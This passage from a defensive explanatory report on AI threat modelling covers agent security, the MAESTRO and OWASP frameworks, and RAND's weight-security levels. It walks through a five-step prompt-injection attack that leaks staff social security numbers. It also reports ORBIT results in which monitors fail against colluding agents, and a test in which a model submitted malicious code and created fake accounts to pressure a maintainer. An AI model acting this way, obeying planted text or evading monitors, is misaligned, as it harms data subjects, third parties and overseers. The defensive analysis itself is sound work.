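- **Privilege:** Whose permissions does the assistant use when it acts on a passage?
- **State:** What stays in the index or memory and can affect later answers?

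The privilege question raises what security engineers call the confused deputy problem. The stranger isn't allowed to read the contract, but can send an email that causes the assistant to use the employee's access to it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore want the system to record who authorised each action and which untrusted text influenced it.

They mention information-flow control as a promising way to enforce such rules. In a simple version, the application attaches a list of permitted readers to every document, and an answer inherits only the readers that all its sources have in common:

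*R*(answer) = *R*(email) ∩ *R*(contract)

If the employee and the supplier may read the email, and the employee and the lawyer may read the contract, only the employee may read an answer based on both. A program outside the model can then block any request that would send the answer to another server. If it checked every route by which data could leave, it would have blocked EchoLeak's image request however the attacker had written the link.

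The rule is so strict that it interferes with ordinary work. If the employee wants to send the supplier a summary that mentions one harmless date from the contract, the application would refuse or ask for confirmation. People who see many of these requests may start to approve them without reading them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest that a confirmation should name the recipients and the attachment instead of just asking whether to continue.

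An answer can be false even if only permitted people can read it. A stranger's email could say that the supplier has a new bank account, and the assistant could repeat this to an employee who is allowed to see it. The next payment would then go to the wrong person, even though no data left the company. A label showing that the account number came from an unknown sender would help, and so would a rule against changing payment details based only on an email.

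The survey also gives a risk formula, *R* = *f*(*E*, *F*, *I*, *D*, *O*), based on exposure, the feasibility of an attack, impact, the maturity of defences and observability (how well the organisation could reconstruct an incident). It doesn't define *f*, so the formula can serve as a checklist but can't produce a score. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give an assistant that reads private company documents a high priority and a public chatbot without tools a medium one, even if both use the same model.

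One of the survey's eight review questions is whether a team can recover from an incident. To recover, the shop would have to find every answer that used a hostile email, delete the email from the index as well as the mailbox, and check whether the assistant saved anything from it. The survey reports no trial of these questions, so it is unknown whether teams that use them find more threats than those that start from the OWASP list.

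## Agents and multi-agent systems

The shop's document-reading assistant only answers questions, and an employee still has to place the order or send the email. An agent does these things itself, so an injected instruction can take effect before anyone reads the answer.

### What an agent adds to the analysis

Suppose the shop turns the assistant into an agent that reorders stock. Tools convert the model's text into actions, and each tool adds a data flow out of the model. The analyst has to consider everything the model could send along that flow, including requests the designers didn't anticipate. For example, the agent could order ten thousand shelves instead of ten unless the ordering system sets a limit.

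Memory is a data store that the agent both writes and reads, so a note saved from a stranger's email in March could change an order in June.

Delegated credentials let an agent act in someone's name. If it logs in as the purchasing manager, the supplier receives a valid order whether or not the manager wanted one, and the log records only the manager's account. Giving the agent its own account with a spending limit makes its actions traceable and caps the loss.

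Many systems also divide the work among several agents. A message from one agent becomes text in the next agent's prompt, so the difficulty of separating information from instructions recurs at every link. A coordinator with four specialists has eight one-way flows, while four specialists who all talk to one another directly have twelve. With three STRIDE threat types per flow, the first design has 24 combinations of flow and threat, and the second has 36.

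*AI Agents* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, states that conventional application security frameworks were not designed for these attack surfaces. The alliance, an industry body, publishes a method designed for them.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) reviewed six older methods, including STRIDE, and found that none dealt properly with unpredictable agents, attacks on learned components, or agents that collude. Huang's alternative is MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). The analyst sorts the parts of a system into seven layers, lists the threats in each, and looks for threats that cross between layers. The analyst then rates the threats, plans measures against them, and carries out the plan while watching for new threats.

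*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about a company's staff and is small enough to serve as a worked example of the method. A coordinating agent receives the question, a database agent looks up the data, and a messaging agent sends emails. The database has a public table and a private one, which contains social security numbers and is accessible only to privileged users.

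| Layer | In the staff-records system | A threat from Huang's lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model behind each agent | A hidden backdoor in the model |
| 2. Data operations | The two tables | Someone alters a record |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that connects the agents to each other and to their tools | Malicious code in a library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers | An intruder moves from one server to the next |
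| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests and logs | Private data leaks into the logs |
| 6. Security and compliance (cuts across the others) | The access rule for the private table, and any AI tools that look for attacks | An attacker evades those tools |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The three agents at work and the people who use them | Someone manipulates an agent's goal or its use of tools |

The attack that Naik and colleagues designed goes through several layers:

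1. The attacker writes an instruction into a department name in the public table.
2. A manager with access to both tables asks which department Mark works in, and the database agent reads the planted text.
3. The database agent fetches everyone's social security numbers, which the manager is allowed to see.
4. It returns them to the coordinator along with a request to email them to a certain address.
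5. The coordinator passes this on, and the messaging agent sends the email.

The access rule in layer 6 works correctly throughout, because the attacker never opens the private table. An analyst who examined the layers one at a time might record an odd department name in layer 2 as a small data error. MAESTRO's third step, the search for threats between layers, should reveal the danger.

Huang lists five types of threat that cross layers, including data leakage and privilege escalation, but gives no procedure for finding the routes they take. Without a program like the one that builds an attack graph, the analyst has to trace each route by hand, and the lists are little help in tracing the one in this example. Prompt injection appears by name only in an appended set of design patterns, under a conversational agent with few constraints. For several agents working together, the patterns list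 intercepted messages and impersonated agents as threats and recommend that agents authenticate each other. Authentication would not have prevented the attack in this example, because the request to send the email did come from the database agent.

Naik and colleagues recommend checking text before it enters the database, monitoring every exchange between agents, and alerting a person to anything suspicious. The company could also restrict the messaging agent to addresses in the staff directory. That would block this email, but if the database agent has permission to write to the public table, an attacker could instead tell it to copy the numbers there.

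It is unclear how many teams carry out the method in full. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes teams that read about MAESTRO, agreed with it and went back to their usual code scanners, which detect a database connection but not a chain of injected prompts. The alliance released a second version, *MAESTRO v2*, for open review in June 2026. It has ten layers in three groups, one of which covers governance and accountability. More layers may help an analyst find the right specialist for each part, but they also create more boundaries between layers to check for threats.

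### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP (2025) published a separate top ten for agentic applications on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 people. OWASP's newest list for language model applications refers to it. The table applies the ten entries to the staff-records system.

| Entry | What it could mean in the staff-records system |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Planted text turns a question about Mark into a theft |
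| ASI02 Tool misuse | The messaging agent emails private data |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The database agent uses the manager's access on an outsider's behalf |
| ASI04 Supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to the agent software contains a backdoor |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Text in a record leads an agent to run a program |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | An agent saves the planted text and follows it again next week |
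| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | Someone forges a message from the database agent |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One wrong record leads to hundreds of wrong emails |
| ASI09 Exploitation of human trust | The coordinator gives the manager a convincing reason to approve the email |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent pursues an aim nobody gave it and hides this |

The attack on the staff records involves at least the first three entries in the agentic list, but the list, like the one for language models, doesn't show how entries combine. It is still easier to use than MAESTRO for prompting discussion, because its entries describe events and can be read out in a meeting.

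A recent example for the supply chain entry comes from March 2026, when PyPI, the public store of Python software, offered a backdoored version of LiteLLM for three hours. Dozens of agent frameworks use LiteLLM to reach language models, and Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. A company could have installed the backdoored version without changing anything in its own agents.

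Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the risks "are not theoretical", and they name an incident for six of the ten, including EchoLeak for goal hijack. They name none for insecure communication or cascading failures, the two entries that most clearly require several agents. Experiments are therefore a better source on how the arrangement of agents affects security.

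### Star, chain and mesh

In a star, a coordinator gives each specialist its task and collects the results. In a chain, the agents work in a fixed order, each receiving the previous one's output. In a mesh, they pass work to one another freely.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 configurations of roles, links and memory, using the same tasks and scoring for each. The attacker was a user who asked for something harmful, such as a piece of malware, and could not alter the system. The table shows how often systems built on GPT-4o completed the harmful task.

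| Configuration | Browser (100 tasks) | Coding (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star with one general executor | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Star with two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Star with four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

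The best-known result is the rise from 10% to 38% on browser tasks, a factor of 3.8. The star with two specialists also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the single agent (95% against 93%), so a team that tested only for usefulness would have chosen the more dangerous design. The chain did even worse on coding, with a rate 4.5 times that of a single agent, but it completed only one fewer of the 50 ordinary tasks.

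No design was safest on every set of tasks. Among the designs with four specialists, the star was the least safe on browser tasks but the safest on the other two sets. The number of data flows is also a poor guide to safety. The mesh has 50% more data flows than the star, yet it completed less than a quarter as many harmful requests on browser tasks. The desktop results are weaker evidence because there were only 44 tasks, so the rates of 4.5% and 15.9% represent two and seven cases.

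Hagag and colleagues attribute the browser result to how a star splits up a request. A specialist told only to click a button cannot tell that the click is part of a fraud, whereas each agent in the mesh knows the full goal and can refuse. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the coordinator of a star also receives the whole request. The system refused 94% of harmful requests at the planning stage with one executor, but only 40% with two specialists. Something about directing specialists made the coordinator less likely to refuse, perhaps partly the wording of its instructions.

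Giving the agents a shared memory reduced harmful completions from 20.6% to 15.0% in the coding mesh but raised them from 17.5% to 23.8% in the coding star.

### How much depends on the model

Other models' results on the same browser tests were very different. Qwen3-VL went from 9% alone to 40% with two specialists, while GPT-5.4 never exceeded 3% in any configuration and Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeded 7%. On desktop tasks, however, GPT-5.4 completed 11.4% of harmful requests alone and 15.9% with a single executor, a difference of only two cases.

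*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a later test framework, gave similar results. It varied attacks and defences as well as the arrangement of agents. The success rates on harmful browser requests without defences were as follows.

| Model | Alone | Star | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17% | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 5% | 3% |

The increase for Qwen is 19 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 31. Hagag and colleagues present this comparison to demonstrate what the framework can do and make no general claim about arrangements. The two studies share several researchers and a set of browser tasks, so their agreement is not fully independent.

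OMNI-LEAK tests a different attacker, an outsider who plants text, and a different harm, leaked data. Naik and colleagues ran the staff-records attack 3,000 times on each of five models, using ten versions of the planted text, three sizes of database and five ordinary questions. In half the runs, the attacker knew the database's structure. When the attacker didn't know it, GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once in every 7 to 9 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 14 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in 34 to 56. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked them once in all 3,000 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

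Low leak rates can still matter. Naik and colleagues calculate that at one leak per 500 questions, a company of 100 people could lose its data within five days. This assumes that each person asks one question a day and that these questions expose the agent to the planted text as often as the test questions did. Even then, the chance of at least one leak in 500 questions is about 63%.

A variation of the experiment tested the coordinator's effect, which was as irregular as the pattern for stars and meshes. The attacker now wanted the private numbers copied into the public table. This required no messaging agent, so the team could compare a database agent working alone with one under a coordinator. Adding the coordinator made GPT-4.1 roughly three to five times as likely to leak. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack when working alone, but with a coordinator it leaked once in 78 questions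 on the smallest database. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the coordinator made little difference or reduced the leaks.

When Claude Sonnet 4, the safer model, coordinated agents that used GPT-4.1-mini, the system still leaked about once in every 6 to 16 questions. The database agent had rephrased the planted instruction, and the coordinator could no longer recognise it as an attack. When GPT-4.1-mini coordinated agents that used Claude Sonnet 4, four of the six tests produced no leaks. In this system, at least, the agents that first read untrusted text should use the stronger model.

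All three studies found that testing one agent does not predict how a group built from the same model will behave. They also found larger differences between models than many teams would expect from a change of layout, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested. A team therefore has to test its own system with its own model, and repeat the tests when either changes, because it can't choose a safe arrangement from these tables.

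### When the threat comes from the agent

The analysis of the staff-records system has so far assumed a hostile person somewhere. Most of the frameworks covered so far make the same assumption. The Cloud Security Alliance, for example, uses "embedded insider threats" to describe agents that an outsider has taken over. OWASP's entry on rogue agents is broader and covers how an agent behaves once it departs from its purpose, whatever the cause, according to PointGuard AI's vendor page *OWASP ASI10*. SC Media notes in its account of the OWASP list that such an agent's individual actions may look legitimate.

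In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It formally defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the measures that keep it under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act, so the theft of the staff records would not count, because the planted text gave the order. A control incident originates in the AI system, while a cybersecurity incident targets a system. The first can cause the second, as when an agent breaks into someone else's computer.

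In a July 2026 test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Its account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), treats the event as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not act as its developers intended. The model had internet access and its usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the test is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

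Under STRIDE, the fake accounts are spoofing and the malicious code is tampering. But the analyst normally asks what someone could do to each process in the diagram, and here a process did these things to a third party who would not have been in the diagram. Several steps of a conventional analysis need to change.

| Step | Usual approach | When the agent may be the source |
|---|---|---|
| List assets | What the organisation owns or looks after | Add outsiders' systems within the agent's reach, the monitors and logs, and the means of stopping the agent |
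| Draw the diagram | Show the flows the designers intended | Show every flow that the network and credentials allow, with a trust boundary around each agent |
| Find threats | Ask what someone could do to each part | Also ask what each agent could do to everything else |
| Describe the attacker | State what attackers want, know and can do | Start from what the agent knows and can do, because its aims may be unclear |
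| Rate likelihood | Consider how much skill and effort an attack takes | Assume the skill is available, and count how often the agent runs |
| Choose controls | Keep outsiders out | Enforce limits from outside the agent, and be ready to stop it |

It is easy to underestimate how much agents change the likelihood of an incident. If an agent oversteps its limits once in 10,000 tasks and completes 2,000 tasks a day, the organisation should expect an incident about every five days. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and other weaknesses. An analyst might once have rated a forgotten password on a test server as a small risk because no outsider could reach it. That password deserves a higher rating if an agent works on the same network.

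Many of the controls the agencies recommend are familiar, such as giving agents only the access they need, running them on machines that are discarded after one use, allowing connections only to approved addresses, and building a quick way to stop them. The agencies also recommend telling agents clearly what they may and may not do, which is sensible, but instructions alone don't enforce those limits. When the UK institute replayed its scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

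The agencies list monitoring as a separate practice, and checking and protecting the monitors as another. ORBIT provides some evidence on how well monitors work. In one test, several GPT-5.4 agents repaired faults in a shared program while one agent, or a colluding pair, tried to insert a security weakness. The table gives the attack success rate over 50 runs.

| Defence | One hostile agent | Colluding pair |
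|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| A warning in the agents' instructions | 64% | 40% |
| A monitor that judges each action alone | 12% | 30% |
| A monitor that also knows the agent's history | 12% | 34% |
| A separate model that summarises untrusted text | 48% | 24% |

The monitors worked well against one agent but had no measurable effect on a colluding pair. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluder's actions can look harmless, and the weakness exists only in their combination. The monitor with a history had the same limitation because it followed one agent at a time. Reviewing the finished program as a whole might reveal the weakness, but the team did not test this.

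The result for a single hostile agent is probably optimistic. The attacks followed fixed templates and did not adapt to the monitor. The hostile agents were also following the researchers' instructions, so they only approximate an agent that oversteps its limits unprompted. The monitor blocked at least one legitimate action in 28% of ordinary tasks, although the agents usually found another way to finish. Making the monitor less strict reduced these errors but let through 30% of the single-agent attacks instead of 12%.

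After an incident, a team may struggle to tell which definition applies. An agent that emails private data to a stranger may have followed a planted instruction or acted without one, and the email looks the same in both cases. The team needs a record of everything the agent read beforehand. NIST, NSA and CISA include collecting and keeping such evidence among their ten practices, along with contacting affected outsiders, notifying the government and publishing what happened. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools* (2026) reports OWASP's related argument that safety and security cannot remain separate disciplines once a system has autonomy and tools. In this case, specialists in both would need the same log.

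The agencies wrote the ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices may also apply to companies that use such agents. The staff-records system needs much less. If its database agent can only read, and its messaging agent can only write to colleagues, neither can open accounts or submit code to a stranger's project, whatever its model outputs.

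## Frontier model weights and the RAND security levels

A company that builds an assistant or an agent often rents the model, so the developer that trained the model has to protect the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) designed a framework solely for protecting weights. It covers frontier models, which are at least as capable as the most advanced models of their time. The developer decides how strong an attacker it needs to keep out and then looks up the controls for that attacker.

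### Why weights are an unusual asset

Most of a model's value is in a single copy of its weights. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also use the model without monitoring and train it further to remove its refusals, as the attackers with copies of mixture-of-experts models did.

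The developer can encrypt the weights on disk, but a server has to load them into memory in usable form before it can answer requests. A public service therefore keeps usable weights on many internet-connected machines all day.

Theft of weights is also permanent, because a developer can't recall a copied model the way a bank can cancel a stolen card number. Copying leaves the developer's own file unchanged. According to RAND, at least one leading model had already leaked permanently by 2024, and a second case is debatable.

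RAND also chose weights for a practical reason. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture and leave with it, and much training data comes from the public web. Weights are far too large to memorise, and most people who work with them never need to read the whole file.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), each with a matching security level (SL).

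| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
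| SL4 | OC4: leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: the most capable states in their few top-priority operations | A completely isolated network except for production use, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence agency can run OC4 operations routinely and an OC5 operation when its government badly wants a particular model. Each security level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

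SL3 is the first level designed to defend against insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. RAND puts disgruntled employees and foreign crime syndicates in one class because stopping either takes a similar investment. SL3 therefore combines the controls against both.

The layers matter because, from SL3 upwards, RAND assumes that attackers have some access or skill the developer doesn't expect. If an attacker had a one in ten chance of getting through each layer, two independent layers would reduce the chance to 1% and four to 0.01%. But if one administrator's password opens all four, the layers aren't independent, and an attacker who steals it can get through them all.

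### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

To decide which controls belong at which level, RAND listed 38 attack routes in nine groups.

| Group | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploit a flaw in software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Trick an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Break its encryption |
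| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Find a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Train a copy on the model's answers |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Pick up signals that leak from the equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Plant a malicious device |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromise a vendor that has access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribe an employee |

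RAND interviewed 32 experts and used their views to score each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The score represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 security. A control belongs at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the route the control blocks. For example, if a route scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, a control that blocks it would go into SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

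Eight of the routes are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, so a developer that has only dealt with criminals may never have considered them. Some other routes are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

The experts mostly agreed about digital break-ins and SL1 and SL2. They disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scores for state attackers are therefore much weaker evidence than those for amateurs. RAND also expects public records to understate the threat from states, because many state operations never become known.

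### How long a stolen file takes to leave

The size of the weights gives the defender an advantage, because a thief who breaks in over the network has to send the whole file out. The time this takes is

*t* = *S* / *r*

where *S* is the size of the file and *r* is the rate at which data can leave. One terabyte is a million megabytes, so at 10 megabytes a second it takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If the security team notices after six hours and cuts the connection, the thief has 216 gigabytes, which is 22% of the file.

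The size of a model's weights depends on how many parameters it has and how much space each takes up. Thieves who control a powerful enough machine inside the network can compress the weights before sending them out by rounding each parameter to fewer digits. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, but the thieves may accept that.

| Parameters | Space per parameter | File size | Time at 10 MB a second |
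|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2 bytes | 2 TB | 56 hours |
| 500 billion | 2 bytes | 1 TB | 28 hours |
| 500 billion | 1 byte | 500 GB | 14 hours |
| 500 billion | half a byte | 250 GB | 7 hours |
| 35 billion | half a byte | 17.5 GB | 29 minutes |

In the same six hours, the thief would get 86% of the 250-gigabyte version. A developer should therefore base the limit on the smallest version that a thief would still want.

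The limit can't be arbitrarily low, because the model's answers have to leave too. Sending 10,000 people 50 tokens a second each, at about four bytes per token, takes 2 megabytes a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would get a terabyte out in about six days. This may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were incredibly useful and easy to combine with normal use, while others thought they were ineffective and would harm normal use.

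The limit has to apply to all connections together, since ten connections at 10 megabytes a second would carry the terabyte in under three hours. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, because software protections alone are no longer trustworthy against a state. Even then, the limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction needs different controls because the attacker never touches the weights file. Anthropic says three Chinese companies used 16 million queries to train their own models on Claude's answers. At 4,000 characters each, those answers would total about 64 gigabytes, which could be sent in less than two hours at 10 megabytes a second. They are also the kind of data that the service has to send out.

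RAND lists separate controls for attacks made through queries to the model. At SL3, the developer blocks suspicious queries and limits how many a customer can send with the same credentials. At SL5, every answer takes the same time, so an attacker learns nothing from the delay. In the Claude case, a limit per account would have needed to be very strict, because 24,000 accounts sent fewer than 700 queries each on average. Detecting that the accounts were connected would probably have been more useful.

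A rival that trains a model on another model's answers gets an imitation rather than the exact copy it would get by stealing the weights, and the quality of that imitation depends on the rival's skill and computing power. Most of RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks like this one was very uncertain.

### What developers have built on the levels

RAND designed the levels partly for the voluntary safety policies of developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. These policies tied security requirements to a model's capabilities but did not yet contain concrete security plans. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended RAND levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its own security standard, which is mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers and includes limits on outgoing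 data.

A developer's current level is harder to find out. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that no developer states its level publicly, but estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If the estimate is right, most of these companies could stop an opportunistic professional but could not yet reliably stop an insider.

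RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, because existing products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined state and some of the necessary equipment did not exist. RAND recommended developing a device similar to a hardware security module, which is a tamper-resistant box that uses a secret key without releasing it. The new device would use model weights without releasing them. RAND's experts also favoured confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it, but RAND considered it not ready for production in mid-2024.

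*Securing AI from exfiltration* describes two groups that have since taken up the problem. The SL5 Task Force is building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt, and the Intelligence Security Lab is working on highly secure computing clusters. The article also notes that most known frontier models from China have open weights. RAND's levels don't apply to those weights, since anyone can already download them.

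### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Its researchers were working under an Anthropic programme that rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, reports Anthropic's account that the researchers first spent several days failing to break into the company's own software. They then tried business software from other vendors, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours.

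The agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, including some about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that they had limited access to its sales, personnel and IT systems but said that nobody had reached users' conversations, source code or weights. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day.

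Cathedral, which sells security tools, called the result a wake-up call for every American company. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications and had not disclosed all its testing. Cathedral said it had minimized its access to data. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report at the Washington Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

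RAND's levels help explain how both sides can have a point. RAND defines the levels by how well the weights are protected, and the weights were safe in this case. But each level also includes controls for the rest of the company. SL2 requires a developer to review its vendors' security, and SL3 requires that security to match the developer's own. The intrusion is evidence of a weakness in these vendor controls, which Stamos criticised.

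It is much weaker evidence about the weights. Researchers who limit what they access don't find out how far a thief could have gone. RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. A spy could use salaries and private messages to choose an employee to bribe or impersonate, so the stolen data might have helped with the human intelligence routes. Neither side has described a path from the business systems to the weights.

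The speed of the attack is also a problem for RAND's attacker classes, which combine money, skill and staff into one scale. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that three people from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used Claude to break into OpenAI in September 2026. If AI agents let small teams do what used to take a large one, weaker classes of attacker will be able to use some routes that now require stronger ones, and developers will need the matching controls sooner. RAND warned that its scores described feasibility at the time and could change substantially.

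### Verification, cost and misuse

Outsiders can't easily check a developer's level. RAND says its lists of controls are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so there is no certificate to ask for. A developer could also have every listed control and still have its weights stolen from a forgotten copy on a less secure server. A developer at SL4 treats details of its weight security as sensitive, which makes outside checks harder when the stakes are higher. One possible compromise is to let an independent auditor watch the theft attempts that SL4 already requires the developer to stage.

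Strong isolation slows research. Some of RAND's experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. At SL5, engineers trying to fix a serious fault may not be allowed to connect a diagnostic device to the isolated network. Software that lets researchers run experiments on the weights without giving them the file removes part of the conflict between security and research. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes security teams at AI companies as trying to improve protection without slowing development, but this will be difficult at the higher security levels.

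Protecting weights also doesn't prevent misuse of a model that is already running, and RAND leaves this out of its framework. Tom's Hardware reports that a group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. They guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits, which they had learned from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI. The Mercor hackers had got in through LiteLLM, a software package that many agents use. The group could use Mythos without copying its weights, so even SL5 storage would not have kept them out, and Anthropic would have needed to check who was sending the queries.

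## An organisation's posture under the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

RAND's levels cover a single asset, the model weights. The online shop has a fraud model, a document-reading assistant, an agent that reorders stock and many ordinary computers. If its directors want to judge its security posture as a whole, they can use a control framework.

A control framework states the outcomes an organisation should reach and usually leaves the method open, whereas a threat model starts from a possible attack. For example, a threat model might describe a thief who copies the customer database through a forgotten test server. One outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is an up-to-date inventory of systems, which would include that server even if nobody had anticipated the theft.

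### Current and target profiles

Version 2.0 of the framework, published in February 2024, is voluntary and has 106 detailed outcomes under six functions. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, treats the governance function as central to the other five.

| Function | What it covers | Example for the shop's fraud model |
|---|---|---|
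| Govern | Strategy, policy and responsibilities | The directors decide who may approve a new model |
| Identify | Knowledge of assets and risks | The team records where the training data came from |
| Protect | Safeguards | Only two engineers can change the fraud labels |
| Detect | Finding possible attacks | An alarm sounds if the model suddenly holds back far fewer orders |
| Respond | Action during an incident | Staff check large orders by hand |
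| Recover | Return to normal operation | The team restores last month's model and data |

An organisation compares its current profile, which records the outcomes it achieves now and how well, with its target profile, which records what it wants to achieve. It then plans work to close the gaps. For example, a shop might back up its orders every night but keep no old models. If its target is to restore any model from the past six months within a day, it needs more storage, a written procedure and a practice run.

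Each organisation sets its own target profile, so a company can close the gap between its current and target profiles by lowering the target. A customer who hears that a supplier "meets the framework" should ask to see the target profile.

### The draft profile for AI

NIST also publishes community profiles, which suggest priorities for a whole field. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, drafted one for AI with three focus areas:

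- **Secure** covers the protection of AI systems, including their data and suppliers.
- **Defend** covers the use of AI in security work, such as sorting through alarms.
- **Thwart** covers preparation for attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails.

Even a company that uses no AI needs the third area. The second area brings its own risks. Megas and colleagues describe a network monitor that keeps learning while in use. An intruder who repeatedly sets off its alarm without doing any damage can train it to treat this behaviour as harmless, then attack in the same way. Megas and colleagues recommend checking the data the monitor learns from or turning off learning during use.

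Every outcome has a proposed priority for each focus area of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). Outcomes rated 3 are less urgent but still important. Megas and colleagues call these ratings subjective and expect organisations to adjust them. Many entries contain only a note that standard cybersecurity practices apply, so a team can keep its existing process for those outcomes.

The table follows three outcomes from the conventional version to the AI version and then to the shop.

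| Conventional outcome | Priority (secure, defend, thwart) | Addition for AI | Possible gap at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of software, services and systems (ID.AM-02) | 2, 2, 3 | Include models, programming interfaces, keys, agents and data, with their connections and permissions | The list has the email program but not the assistant that reads its mailboxes |
| Keep an inventory of data and its metadata (ID.AM-07) | 1, 1, 3 | Record the origin of training data, its terms of use and any changes made to it during training | Nobody knows how the seller compiled the list of fraud addresses |
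| Manage, assess and record changes (ID.RA-07) | 2, 1, 1 | Keep versions of training data and model settings, and test the model even after small changes | A new fraud model goes into service every month without review |

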